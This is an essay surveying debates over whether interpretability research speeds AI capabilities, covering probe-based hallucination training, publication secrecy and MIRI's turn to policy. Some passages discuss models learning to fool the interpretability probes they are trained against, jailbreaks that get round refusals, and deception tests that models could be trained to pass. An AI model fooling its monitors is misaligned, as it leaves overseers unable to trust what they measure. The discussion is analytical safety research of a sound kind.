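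The best-measured result so far concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, write long answers to questions about history, law, biology and other subjects. They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to pick out the factual claims and check them on the web. They used the results as labels to train probes on Gemma's activations. One probe finds claims, and another estimates whether each is false.

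When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and Gemma trains on these scores. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The figure breaks down as follows:

- 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate.
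- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

Most of the improvement depends on running the probes while the model writes. With no further training, the original model cut its hallucinations by roughly 31% when the probes marked where it should correct itself. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations and dealt badly with 42% of those.

Interpretability mainly made the training cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score the corrections directly would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps of training. The probes cost about $3,800. Another cheap method was to have Gemma rate its own corrections out of ten. When each method chose the best of 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its ratings did not capture. But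 ordinary reward models, which many companies already use, also read a score from a language model's activations, so a company might get similar results with one of those.

The training made the model more reliable but not more capable in general. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored about the same as before, with a two-point drop on one general knowledge test and a one-point rise on a set of hard science questions. Its answers contained almost exactly as many factual claims as before, so it did not improve by saying less. A model that makes fewer things up is safer to rely on and easier to sell, so the result also fits Soares's view that the same understanding helps both alignment and capabilities.

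### Does training on interpretability spoil it for safety?

Apart from the ordering claim, Goodfire's critics worry that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to fool it, a concern Olah and Yudkowsky had already raised. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes intentional design as an apparent case of this mistake, which people in AI safety call "the most forbidden technique". It leaves open whether choosing among the parts of an update, instead of punishing bad thoughts, makes enough difference.

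McGrath accepts that naive versions fail in this way. To avoid this, his company ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations do not change during training. Prasad and colleagues later ran the probes on the trained model and found that they still worked. They conclude that, in this case, learning to correct mistakes was easier than learning to fool the probes, but say that this might change with more training.

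Developers may also want to keep interpretability as an independent test, as Amodei does, but a test is less informative if the model was trained on it. McGrath calls this a real tension and suggests training with tools that take few resources to run and testing with different, more demanding ones. He admits that many of the tools share assumptions about how models store information, so one kind of training might weaken several of them at once. He also describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

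The essay also discusses the fear that interpretability could help AI improve itself until it becomes superintelligent. McGrath writes that he does not want this and that Goodfire is not trying to do it. The company wants to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models and to speed up alignment. But Goodfire's aims don't address Soares's concern that someone else would use the findings. A method that let models learn from far fewer examples would be valuable to every company that trains them.

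Nanda is less worried, partly because he does not expect leading companies to use model internals in training soon. He thinks adding this to their highly optimised systems would be a nuisance. Another researcher replied that the changes would take a few days. If so, companies are more likely to be waiting for a big enough gain than for better software.

### Why have the gains been small?

Someone suggested that Nanda's study of the modular arithmetic network might one day help models learn faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability worried him least, because it deals with toy models and puzzles about how training works, which are far from the best systems. He thought any effect on capabilities would be indirect, perhaps through the general science of deep learning or by attracting more people to the field, and that the safety benefits would outweigh it. In his 2025 interview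 with 80,000 Hours, he argued more broadly that over the past decade people have made AI more capable mainly by taking a very simple idea and spending millions of dollars on computing power.

This explains the record fairly well but is less reassuring about the future. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from reverse-engineering networks to solving measurable safety problems on current models. This focus makes the work more useful for safety, but it might also make it useful for capabilities. His argument about toy models therefore applies to less of the field than it used to.

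In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël warned that useful interpretability might be too dangerous to publish. In a later review he said he had probably been wrong, because interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities and it seemed easier to use it to remove an ability than to add one. He doubted that an architecture based on an interpretability discovery would stay competitive, given the "bitter lesson" that general methods using more compute tend to beat designs built on human insight. Still, he would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a completely new kind of AI that needed much less data.

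He attributes the lack of harm to the weakness of the field's tools. He could not name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that did a practical job on a realistic model better than older methods. Tools that weak would not help alignment much either. Some results from 2026 are better, but the small capability gains from earlier years are poor evidence about what successful interpretability would do.

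### Have the safety gains come later?

The capability examples do come first. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier is from 2013, H3 from 2022 and Hyena from early 2023, while Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment is from 2025. In August 2025, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* said that the field still had no real success story in safety. Potts's example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery.

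Probes are the best counterexample from that time. Nanda and his colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The model often helped with these requests, but its activations still represented them as harmful. The probes caught about 99.9% of them, including kinds of jailbreak they had not been trained on. Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that people would probably be too impressed by this number, because attackers had not yet had much chance to try to fool the probes. He also cited work at Anthropic that used probes on its leading models to detect requests for help with biological weapons and serious cybercrime.

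By April 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to find problems during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. No company has published a comparable example of interpretability making a leading model generally more capable. So on the narrow definition of the field, capability gains came before safety gains, but safety gains reached a leading model first. On Potts's broad definition, capability gains came first and also reached leading models first, because better ways of tracking word order were in use years earlier.

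Neither history tests Soares's prediction, because nobody has fully understood a network. The designers of H3 borrowed a test, and Prasad and colleagues read a useful signal from a network they did not otherwise explain. The safety results also come from partial understanding. They help developers notice misuse and bad behaviour, which is much less than Soares means by alignment.

In another success from this period, researchers at Google DeepMind found a concept that the chess program AlphaZero used and top human players did not, and taught it to several grandmasters, including former world champions. This made the program neither stronger nor safer, but people learned from it, as Olah had hoped they would from microscope AI. Nanda said it was the only example of this he knew of.

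### What companies don't publish

AI companies keep most of their training methods private, so the public record could be missing the most important cases. A company that used interpretability to train its models faster would have a strong commercial reason to keep that secret, but it would gain from telling regulators and customers if interpretability made its models safer. The record therefore probably understates capability gains relative to safety gains, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

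There is also some reason to think the missing gains are not enormous. Nanda leads interpretability research at one of these companies, and he still attributes progress mainly to simple ideas and computing power. But he may not know what other companies are doing, and he could not disclose his employer's secrets.

The published experiments also used small models. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, and Goodfire's experiment used a model with 12 billion. These sizes partly reflect the budgets of the universities and start-ups that did the work, which can rarely afford to train a model as large as the leading ones. They don't show that the methods would stop working on larger models.

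## Should interpretability findings be kept private?

In April 2023 Soares suggested that interpretability researchers might eventually have to keep their findings private for safety, as AI companies already do with many of theirs to stay ahead of competitors. Many researchers wanted to keep publishing, and Soares largely agreed that they should for now. They disagree about whether the field will ever need to keep its findings private, and about how much doing so would slow its work.

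### Soares's proposal

In a short post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares says that he has long publicly supported interpretability research and still does, but that researchers need not do all of it in the open forever. If they come to understand AI well enough to significantly improve the most capable systems, he wants them to keep that understanding private.

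He did not think they had reached that point. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to such findings, that it needed to grow, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would come across serious capability improvements first, so it would have to go private some time before it succeeded.

He proposed a network of people in different organisations who would share what they learned freely with one another and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He gave a more ambitious version in a statement for Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a post two alignment researchers published later that month. If he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large, thriving community closed to the outside world. Its members would not use their findings to advance capabilities until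 humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

Soares thought that open research directly into capabilities was a much bigger problem than published interpretability work. He wrote that anyone campaigning for people to keep their AI insights private should start there, long before turning to interpretability. He accepted that secrecy slows research down, and that publishing could in principle bring dangerous AI closer and still improve humanity's chances, though he suspected that this doesn't happen in practice. He had no good solution and left the decision to the researchers. He mainly wanted people to still be able to say there was a tradeoff.

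In the post, Soares doesn't explain how researchers would know they were getting close to a dangerous finding, who would choose the network's members, or what would happen to someone who broke the promise. One commenter suggested non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. They accepted that this would make research less efficient, but wanted somebody to start testing it immediately.

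### MIRI's own policy

MIRI had already gone much further with its own research. In 2018 it adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI worried about speeding up capabilities, but it admitted that some of its fears might be paranoid or silly. It also wanted its researchers to think more freely. People who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and checking was hard because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. Researchers said their discussions went further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release.

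MIRI also thought outsiders were not missing much. It compared its research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism but could pass on his intuitions only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI thought its researchers would concentrate better if they stopped wondering how their work looked to other people.

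MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble recruiting researchers and judging their ability, and it would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. Others could not build on its results, and donors would have trouble telling whether the work deserved their money. On balance, MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its research.

These reasons apply only partly to interpretability. Few people outside MIRI were using its theories, so it could keep them private without slowing down many others. Interpretability researchers study the kind of network that companies already train, so secrecy might prevent more harm in their field. But they also constantly use one another's methods, so secrecy would slow down far more people.

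### What MIRI's experience can teach

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that MIRI's main private research had failed and offered three possible explanations: MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't know which was right, and he didn't mention secrecy. Secrecy may have made the work worse, since outsiders can sometimes spot mistakes that a small group misses. But nobody ran an open version of the same programme, so there is no way to tell.

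MIRI published some other work in those years, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents. It warned that its public research was not representative of the rest, so comparing the two wouldn't be fair either. The failure also means there was probably no breakthrough to protect, so we can't tell from MIRI's experience whether a private group could keep a dangerous finding away from AI companies.

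*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) shows some of the everyday problems secrecy causes. It discusses a small team that Soares mentored from September 2022. The team could share its own ideas with outsiders but needed Soares's approval to share his. In practice they could not easily separate the two, because the point of the project was to learn how Soares thought. Before telling anyone about an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which of his ideas it came from, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were too close to capabilities insights.

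Kwa thought the team was too cautious. He did not think it had enough evidence for its fear that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI. When the team finally described its work to an outside researcher, the researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Any closed group risks learning about such problems late, which is a serious risk for a field that may not have much time.

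Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. Kwa mainly blamed the poor results on the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods, and trouble communicating with him. Kwa's account is therefore better evidence that secrecy delays criticism than that it ruined the project. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so a group could work in public until its results became impressive and then go private, which is very close to what Soares recommended for interpretability.

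MIRI was still facing questions from donors years later. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader complained that MIRI had intentionally withheld most of its work, and asked for a list of its projects and their costs. A MIRI employee confirmed that MIRI had adopted the policy for fear of bringing superintelligence closer, but thought the reader was overestimating how much it had withheld for that reason. The employee also said the policy was not why MIRI doesn't publish complete lists of its work. Even so, the exchange is much like what MIRI had predicted in 2018.

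### Yudkowsky on using up the remaining time

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (September 2021), Yudkowsky made a broader case against publishing. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers use up when they publish, gaining status and a higher salary while bringing AGI slightly closer for everybody.

He distinguished five levels of openness, each of which uses up more time than the one before:

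1. The researcher tells only a few colleagues about the result.
2. The company announces and demonstrates it.
3. A paper explains how to reproduce it.
4. The researchers release their code.
5. They release the trained model.

Even the second level helps competitors, who learn that something is possible and worth trying. The researcher's prestige also grows at each level, so Yudkowsky thought asking everyone to hold back voluntarily was futile. He wanted companies, especially DeepMind, to let researchers keep discoveries to themselves and still get promotions, good salaries and support for their projects. He also wanted researchers to work in small groups that didn't share everything with the rest of the company. If 150 employees knew an idea, he expected one of them to mention it to an outsider over a beer.

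He thought that companies would be too late if they waited until AGI was obviously close before keeping their research private. By then nearly everything needed to build AGI would be public, and a competitor might catch up in three months. The first few groups to build AGI might be careful with it, but he expected that a later one would not. Even with a lucky breakthrough in alignment, the developers would need time to apply it, and they would have to do much of their work without publishing or demonstrating it.

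Yudkowsky was talking about AI research in general, and his argument is strongest for work that directly makes AI more capable, which is also where Soares wanted secrecy to begin. The argument applies to an interpretability finding only if the finding brings dangerous AI closer, and few published findings have noticeably done so.

His worry about leaks is a problem for Soares's network, which would be hard to keep secure if it were large enough to be productive. Membership would be especially awkward for people who work at AI companies. A researcher at Anthropic can hardly promise that nobody will use her findings to advance capabilities if she has to share them with colleagues who work on capabilities. She could make the promise more honestly if her company had the kind of internal barriers Yudkowsky wanted.

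### Hobbhahn and Chan's advice

The debate became more practical after H3, the language-model design partly inspired by research on induction heads. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, concern about H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post. They concluded that no single rule would suit the whole field, and that researchers should choose the audience for each finding based on how much it would help alignment and how much it would help capabilities.

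They give several reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard and will need many people, who can't build on work they haven't seen. Academics need publications for their careers, and newcomers need them to get noticed. Researchers also take more care when they know that others will check their work. In 2023 and 2024, for example, two teams published competing, peer-reviewed explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. If either team had kept its explanation private, other researchers would not have known about the disagreement.

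On the other side, Hobbhahn and Chan point out that nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet, and that most people who read a machine learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment. Publishing a test for deception also makes it easier for developers to train their models to pass it. When in doubt, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend starting with a small audience. A researcher might first send a private document to a few trusted people, then post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, and only later submit a paper to a conference. These boundaries are not very secure. Nanda's study of modular arithmetic spread widely among academics after his Twitter posts about it went viral.

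Hobbhahn and Chan would be most careful with fundamental insights that could change how people design or train networks. They worry less about probes, and very little about another example of a known kind of circuit. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that finding out what an AI values is safer than finding out how it plans, because developers can use knowledge of its planning to improve it. It also argues that explanations written for people are safer than explanations an AI could use to improve itself. The post compares risky findings to the smallpox samples that a few secure laboratories still keep, but calls the analogy imperfect. One flaw is that anyone who understands a finding can repeat it, without having to steal anything from a laboratory.

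Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a record of publishing without causing harm would not be very reassuring. Someone who has safely published five minor results has learned little about what would happen if the sixth were a breakthrough.

They also asked several researchers for their opinions. One, identified only as Richard, wanted to publish almost everything and thought the field had much bigger things to worry about. Stephen Casper thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it at all. Nanda broadly agreed. He cared more about which projects people chose, and he didn't want researchers in the field to earn the most respect by making models better. He opposed secrecy, and he told beginners to stop worrying, since a first project without a mentor was very unlikely to produce a real capabilities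 advance.

Casper's and Nanda's advice works if researchers can choose projects that help alignment much more than capabilities. Soares doubts that they can. Another contributor, Lucius, thought alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. If he is right, researchers who avoid all dangerous work will also miss the understanding that alignment requires.

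A commenter replied that publishing must help safety relatively more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* likewise argues that interpretability tools, used correctly, improve alignment much more than capabilities. But Soares had already rejected this kind of argument, because some alignment projects may need a fixed number of years however quickly the rest of the field advances.

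Another commenter, who taught students at the University of Melbourne, gave a more practical reason for openness. Academics will publish anyway, and the commenter's colleagues were already producing many papers that people in AI safety would call capabilities work. If some of them switched to interpretability, they would choose interesting or prestigious topics, and many of those would also have capability uses, but the switch would still be an improvement. A closed network could not easily recruit these academics.

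### Tools that improve through use

A commenter on Soares's post argued that he was thinking of interpretability as a search for insights, when much of it is building tools. The commenter cited PyTorch, the free software that many AI researchers use to build neural networks. It became good because thousands of people used it, complained about it, corrected its documentation, and rewrote parts of it. An interpretability tool might need the same work, which a small private group could not provide.

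The commenter accepted that good public tools would probably make AI more capable, and imagined two worlds. In the first, capabilities are six months further ahead after five years, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so. In the second, AI has progressed more slowly and nobody has the tools. The commenter preferred the first world. The six-month figure was only illustrative.

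This is a strong argument for publishing ordinary software, such as programs that record activations or train sparse autoencoders. It is less convincing if developers can learn from the tools how to build better models but not how to control them. A participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected a similar outcome, in which someone would use the better-understood components to build an AGI that people still did not understand.

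Researchers might publish their tools and keep only the most dangerous discoveries private. This would delay other people but not stop them, because a good enough tool would let them make the same discoveries. The delay would be longest for discoveries that require a lot of skill or a very large model.

### Does the worry stop useful work?

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a post from October 2023, complains that people in alignment have become afraid to do anything connected with AI. It cites MIRI's policy and Soares's April post as examples. It does not object in principle to slowing AI down, but it distinguishes a government ban, which would apply to everyone, from worried individuals holding back, which leaves the companies to carry on without them.

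The author expects keeping findings private to make alignment research worse, because researchers will avoid promising topics and stop talking freely, and the people building the most powerful systems will never see their results. In the author's view, nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning how to build a general intelligence, so someone who avoids every idea that might help capabilities will probably avoid the useful ones. The author agrees with Soares that alignment and capabilities depend on much of the same knowledge, but concludes that researchers should worry less about timelines.

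Soares had not asked anyone to stop doing interpretability, though the complaint fairly describes what could go wrong. In a long reply, one alignment researcher said that the post exaggerated and that people should weigh each decision separately. The researcher kept private the ideas that anyone building AGI would have to discover sooner or later, and waited to discuss them until someone else published them, because open discussion then did little extra harm. The researcher found such decisions stressful and never knew whether they were right, but still preferred deciding case by case to following a blanket rule.

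This approach suits an idea that only AGI developers need. It is worse for an idea that alignment researchers need a long time to develop, because they lose the years they could have spent on it before someone else published it.

### An invented example

These arguments depend on how much slower private research would be and how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive if findings were published. Suppose we could measure understanding of AI in units. Findings begin to make AI more powerful once the field has 40 units, and researchers can align AI once they have 100. The field gains 10 units a year if researchers publish and 8 if they work in private. Dangerous AI arrives in year 12, or in year 9 if researchers publish what they learn beyond 40 units.

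If they publish everything, they can align AI in year 10, which is a year too late. If they work in private from the start, they finish in year 12.5, which is also too late. But they can publish for four years, until they reach 40 units, and then learn the other 60 in private:

40/10 + 60/8 = 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 years

This is half a year before dangerous AI arrives, so Soares's advice is the only policy of the three that works.

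The answer depends on the numbers. If private research yields only 6 units a year and publication brings dangerous AI forward by just one year, to year 11, only openness succeeds. If the original speeds and dates hold but alignment needs 200 units, no policy succeeds. The table gives the year in which researchers can align AI, followed by the year in which dangerous AI arrives.

| Policy | Original numbers | Slower private research, less harm from publishing | Alignment needs 200 units |
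|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 10 / 9: too late | 10 / 11: in time | 20 / 9: too late |
| Keep everything private | 12.5 / 12: too late | 16.7 / 12: too late | 25 / 12: too late |
| Publish up to 40 units, then go private | 11.5 / 12: in time | 14 / 12: too late | 24 / 12: too late |

If publishing brings dangerous AI forward by only the six months imagined in the comment about tools, and the other original numbers stay the same, dangerous AI arrives in year 11.5. Openness then succeeds with a year and a half to spare, while switching to privacy succeeds with only half a year to spare.

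Real researchers would not know when they had reached 40 units. With the original numbers, if they go private at 20 units, they finish in year 12, exactly when dangerous AI arrives. If they wait until they have passed 40, they have already published something dangerous. So they have to go private between the second and fourth years without knowing where either limit is. Leaks would be worse still, because researchers would work more slowly and lose the time that secrecy was supposed to save.

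Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The evidence so far suggests that published interpretability findings have sped up capabilities only a little, and even Soares thought in 2023 that the field was not yet advanced enough to be dangerous. That supports publishing most findings for now, but it does not show how researchers could recognise when to stop.

### What laboratories and independent groups do

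Interpretability researchers at competing organisations still share a good deal in public. Sharkey and colleagues' survey of the field's unsolved problems, published in a journal in September 2025, has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, independent groups such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and several universities. This is the cooperation across organisations that Soares wanted, but anyone can read the survey, including people who work on capabilities.

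CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) describes a *TIME* article about leading companies that now restrict access to their most capable models because of risks in cybersecurity and biological research. One example is Claude Mythos. Yet Anthropic published a detailed account of the features it had found inside Mythos Preview and what happened when it changed them. In Yudkowsky's terms, Anthropic withheld the trained model but described some of what it had learned from it. Outside researchers can learn from the account but can't check it against the model's activations.

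Goodfire publishes some of its work and keeps some private for commercial reasons. It promised technical demonstrations and papers in the weeks after it announced intentional design in February 2026. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a platform for understanding models and improving their behaviour, which the company uses in its own research and with its customers. Commercial privacy can keep a method from competitors, but it doesn't require a company to promise not to advance capabilities, and some customers may be paying for better models.

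So far, companies seem to withhold findings mainly because of concerns about misuse or competition, and neither reason requires the kind of network Soares proposed. In 2023, Lucius urged the field to agree early on how different organisations could share dangerous findings safely, perhaps starting with informal confidentiality agreements. If researchers wait until they have such a finding, they will have to work out the rules when delay would be most harmful.

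## Why did MIRI turn from technical research to policy?

MIRI turned to policy because its leaders came to think that alignment research would not succeed in time, and because in 2023 politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI did not mention a fear that interpretability would make AI more capable in its official explanation. Soares did use that fear as an argument for stopping AI development, but in his own essay, months after the turn had begun.

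### Looking for another plan

In December 2020, Soares admitted that MIRI's main private research had largely failed. He said that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was moving slowly. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress, though with disappointing results. Soares thought the whole field faced a deadline, so it was better to abandon slow work for something with a real chance of producing an aligned AGI. Some researchers left MIRI, some tried to save the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

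MIRI listed three things it might do next: host many different approaches to alignment, commit to a single new one, or carry ideas from the failed research into later plans. All three were technical and none involved policy, even though MIRI's research leaders were also quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, debating with other researchers, and writing up its views. It kept its Agent Foundations team but did not try to expand it. It also helped set up a shared office for other organisations working on AI risk. A MIRI employee later wrote, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, that a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

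Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus recounts that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but that Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" in it and his pessimism has not changed much since.

He did not expect politics to help either. In *AGI Ruin*, two months later, he argued that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. Bourgon later explained that the difficulties of an international ban had seemed so obvious that MIRI placed much more hope in a technical solution, even though it had made little progress towards one. The hope was roughly that somebody would align a powerful AI first, and that this AI would help to stop others from building a dangerous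 one.

### What changed in 2023

In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon described three developments that had changed the leaders' minds. One was the bad news that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some people at MIRI had expected, which made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers took part in a poll on how long it would take for AGI to arrive. The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6, but one person had answered 52.

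The other two developments were more encouraging. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. His article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by how sensibly people with no technical background reacted.

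Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had also begun to speak up, making public statements that Bourgon thought were pivotal. Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a forum in the US Senate, where majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking each of them how likely AI was to cause a doomsday. Bourgon would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

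This was evidence that politicians would listen, not that they would agree to a ban. Bourgon still wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI could therefore turn to policy while still pessimistic about it, since it only had to become a little more hopeful about politics as it lost hope in research.

### The January 2024 strategy

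Bourgon had become chief executive in October 2023, when Soares moved from that job to the presidency. The update gave MIRI three objectives:

- Policy: to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of careless or malicious hands.
- Communications: to explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the policy work.
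- Research: to continue some alignment research and to add research that would help with the other two objectives.

Bourgon expected the first two to take priority over the third. If governments were not ready for a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

He gave the same reason for the halt as for the turn. Alignment researchers needed more time, and MIRI had become more pessimistic about their work succeeding unless governments provided that time. In a December 2024 update, MIRI wrote more bluntly that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

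### Was MIRI afraid of what interpretability might reveal?

In the January update, Bourgon complains that alignment research is slow and that most of it avoids the hardest problems. He does not mention interpretability or argue that alignment research makes AI more capable. In its official case for a moratorium, MIRI has come closest to mentioning interpretability on its 2026 home page, where it writes that people do not understand the inside of current systems well enough to control them completely. This complaint, that interpretability researchers have found out too little so far, is almost the opposite of Soares's worry about what will happen if they succeed.

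In his October 2023 essay, Soares drew a policy conclusion from the ordering claim and from his doubt that regulators could tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. He argued that people should campaign less for a pause to allow more alignment research and more to "stop entirely", and then look for another way to a good future. He suggested uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

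Soares made the link in writing, but as a personal argument, and only in October, about eight months after MIRI began speaking to the general public about the danger. He may have held the view earlier, since he had mentioned a version of it in July 2022, but nobody has published evidence that it influenced MIRI's decision. Bourgon thanked him for his thoughts on the January update, so he had an opportunity to suggest the argument, but the update doesn't include it.

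The essay's point about fake solutions does seem to have made it into the update. In a footnote, Bourgon wrote that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to resume work on capabilities, and he offered Soares's idea of uploading people, or making them more intelligent, as a way around this. According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence and should leave it to smarter people. The reason they gave was again the difficulty of the work, not its side effects.

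MIRI's earlier behaviour also suggests that the fear was not decisive. In 2018 it already worried that its research might speed up AI, but it carried on and kept the results private. It has not discouraged interpretability since the turn either, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still wanted a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. Even if interpretability had no use for capabilities, MIRI would still have had reasons to turn to policy, because its research programme had failed, its forecast was about nine years, and the Senate was more attentive than expected.

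A person who accepts the ordering claim has less reason to respond to slow progress by hiring more researchers, because their findings might also bring the deadline closer. The claim could therefore have made a halt more attractive to Soares. Someone replying from MIRI's side to a critic of the January update said a different premise was the important one. The respondent was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would have been much less keen on government intervention without that assumption.

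### Objections from inside and outside

MIRI's update included one objection, from Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research programme. She supported a short campaign for regulation but thought that in the longer run research was what MIRI did best. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work and to develop safety standards that regulators could measure. She thought that governments' scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected to achieve more by persuading the companies and building agreement among scientists than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

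Nearly three of those years have passed, and no government has agreed to the halt MIRI wants, so Thiergart was right to be cautious about the speed of politics. Her alternative is harder to judge, because companies now test their models more carefully but have also kept building stronger ones.

A reader of the update was more worried about its effect on other researchers. The reader thought only ten or twenty people had ever tried to find an original solution to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. That seemed far too few people to show the problem was hopeless. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought light travelled through, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. The reader believed a new idea might likewise solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and did not want a "miasma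 of generalized hopelessness" to stop people from looking for one.

This is a good reason for other people to keep trying, and one person who replied agreed with most of it. It is a weaker reason for MIRI to have stuck with technical research, because its own attempts at new foundations had failed and ten years was about as long as its researchers expected to have. A halt would also give a future Einstein more time. But MIRI might discourage researchers without getting the halt, as predicted by another reader who thought the turn was probably a mistake. Nobody has measured whether MIRI's pessimism led fewer people to go into alignment, and many other readers welcomed the change.

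Another critic warned that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard, and the field then made progress or seemed to, people might stop believing anything MIRI said about AI. MIRI's side replied that its public case also rested on other arguments, but that it wanted to rely partly on this one because it was true. The critic agreed that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

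### The Technical Governance Team

In spring 2024 MIRI started a governance team that did much of what Thiergart had asked for. Its first two members were Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the new priority was communication and policy, though MIRI still supported several technical programmes. Harlan Stewart, who wrote the newsletter, said the team hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year.

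The team's job was to work out the technical side of regulations that would still function as AI approached and passed human intelligence. It began by looking for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. It also answered requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in the working groups that drew up the EU's code of practice for AI, and tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned systems.

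The team's best-known product is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe AI. The team has also studied whether inspectors could track AI chips and check that nobody was using them for large training runs. These are engineering problems, so MIRI still does technical work, although most of the work is no longer about how to give an AI the right goals.

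MIRI had less room for alignment researchers after its turn to policy, and it parted with its Agent Foundations team in 2024. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter at first thought this "a really bad move", because the research might be critical if AI systems could one day help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than staying at MIRI, which had no hope in its work. MIRI has kept a small amount of alignment research in-house.

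### A deliberately blunt campaign

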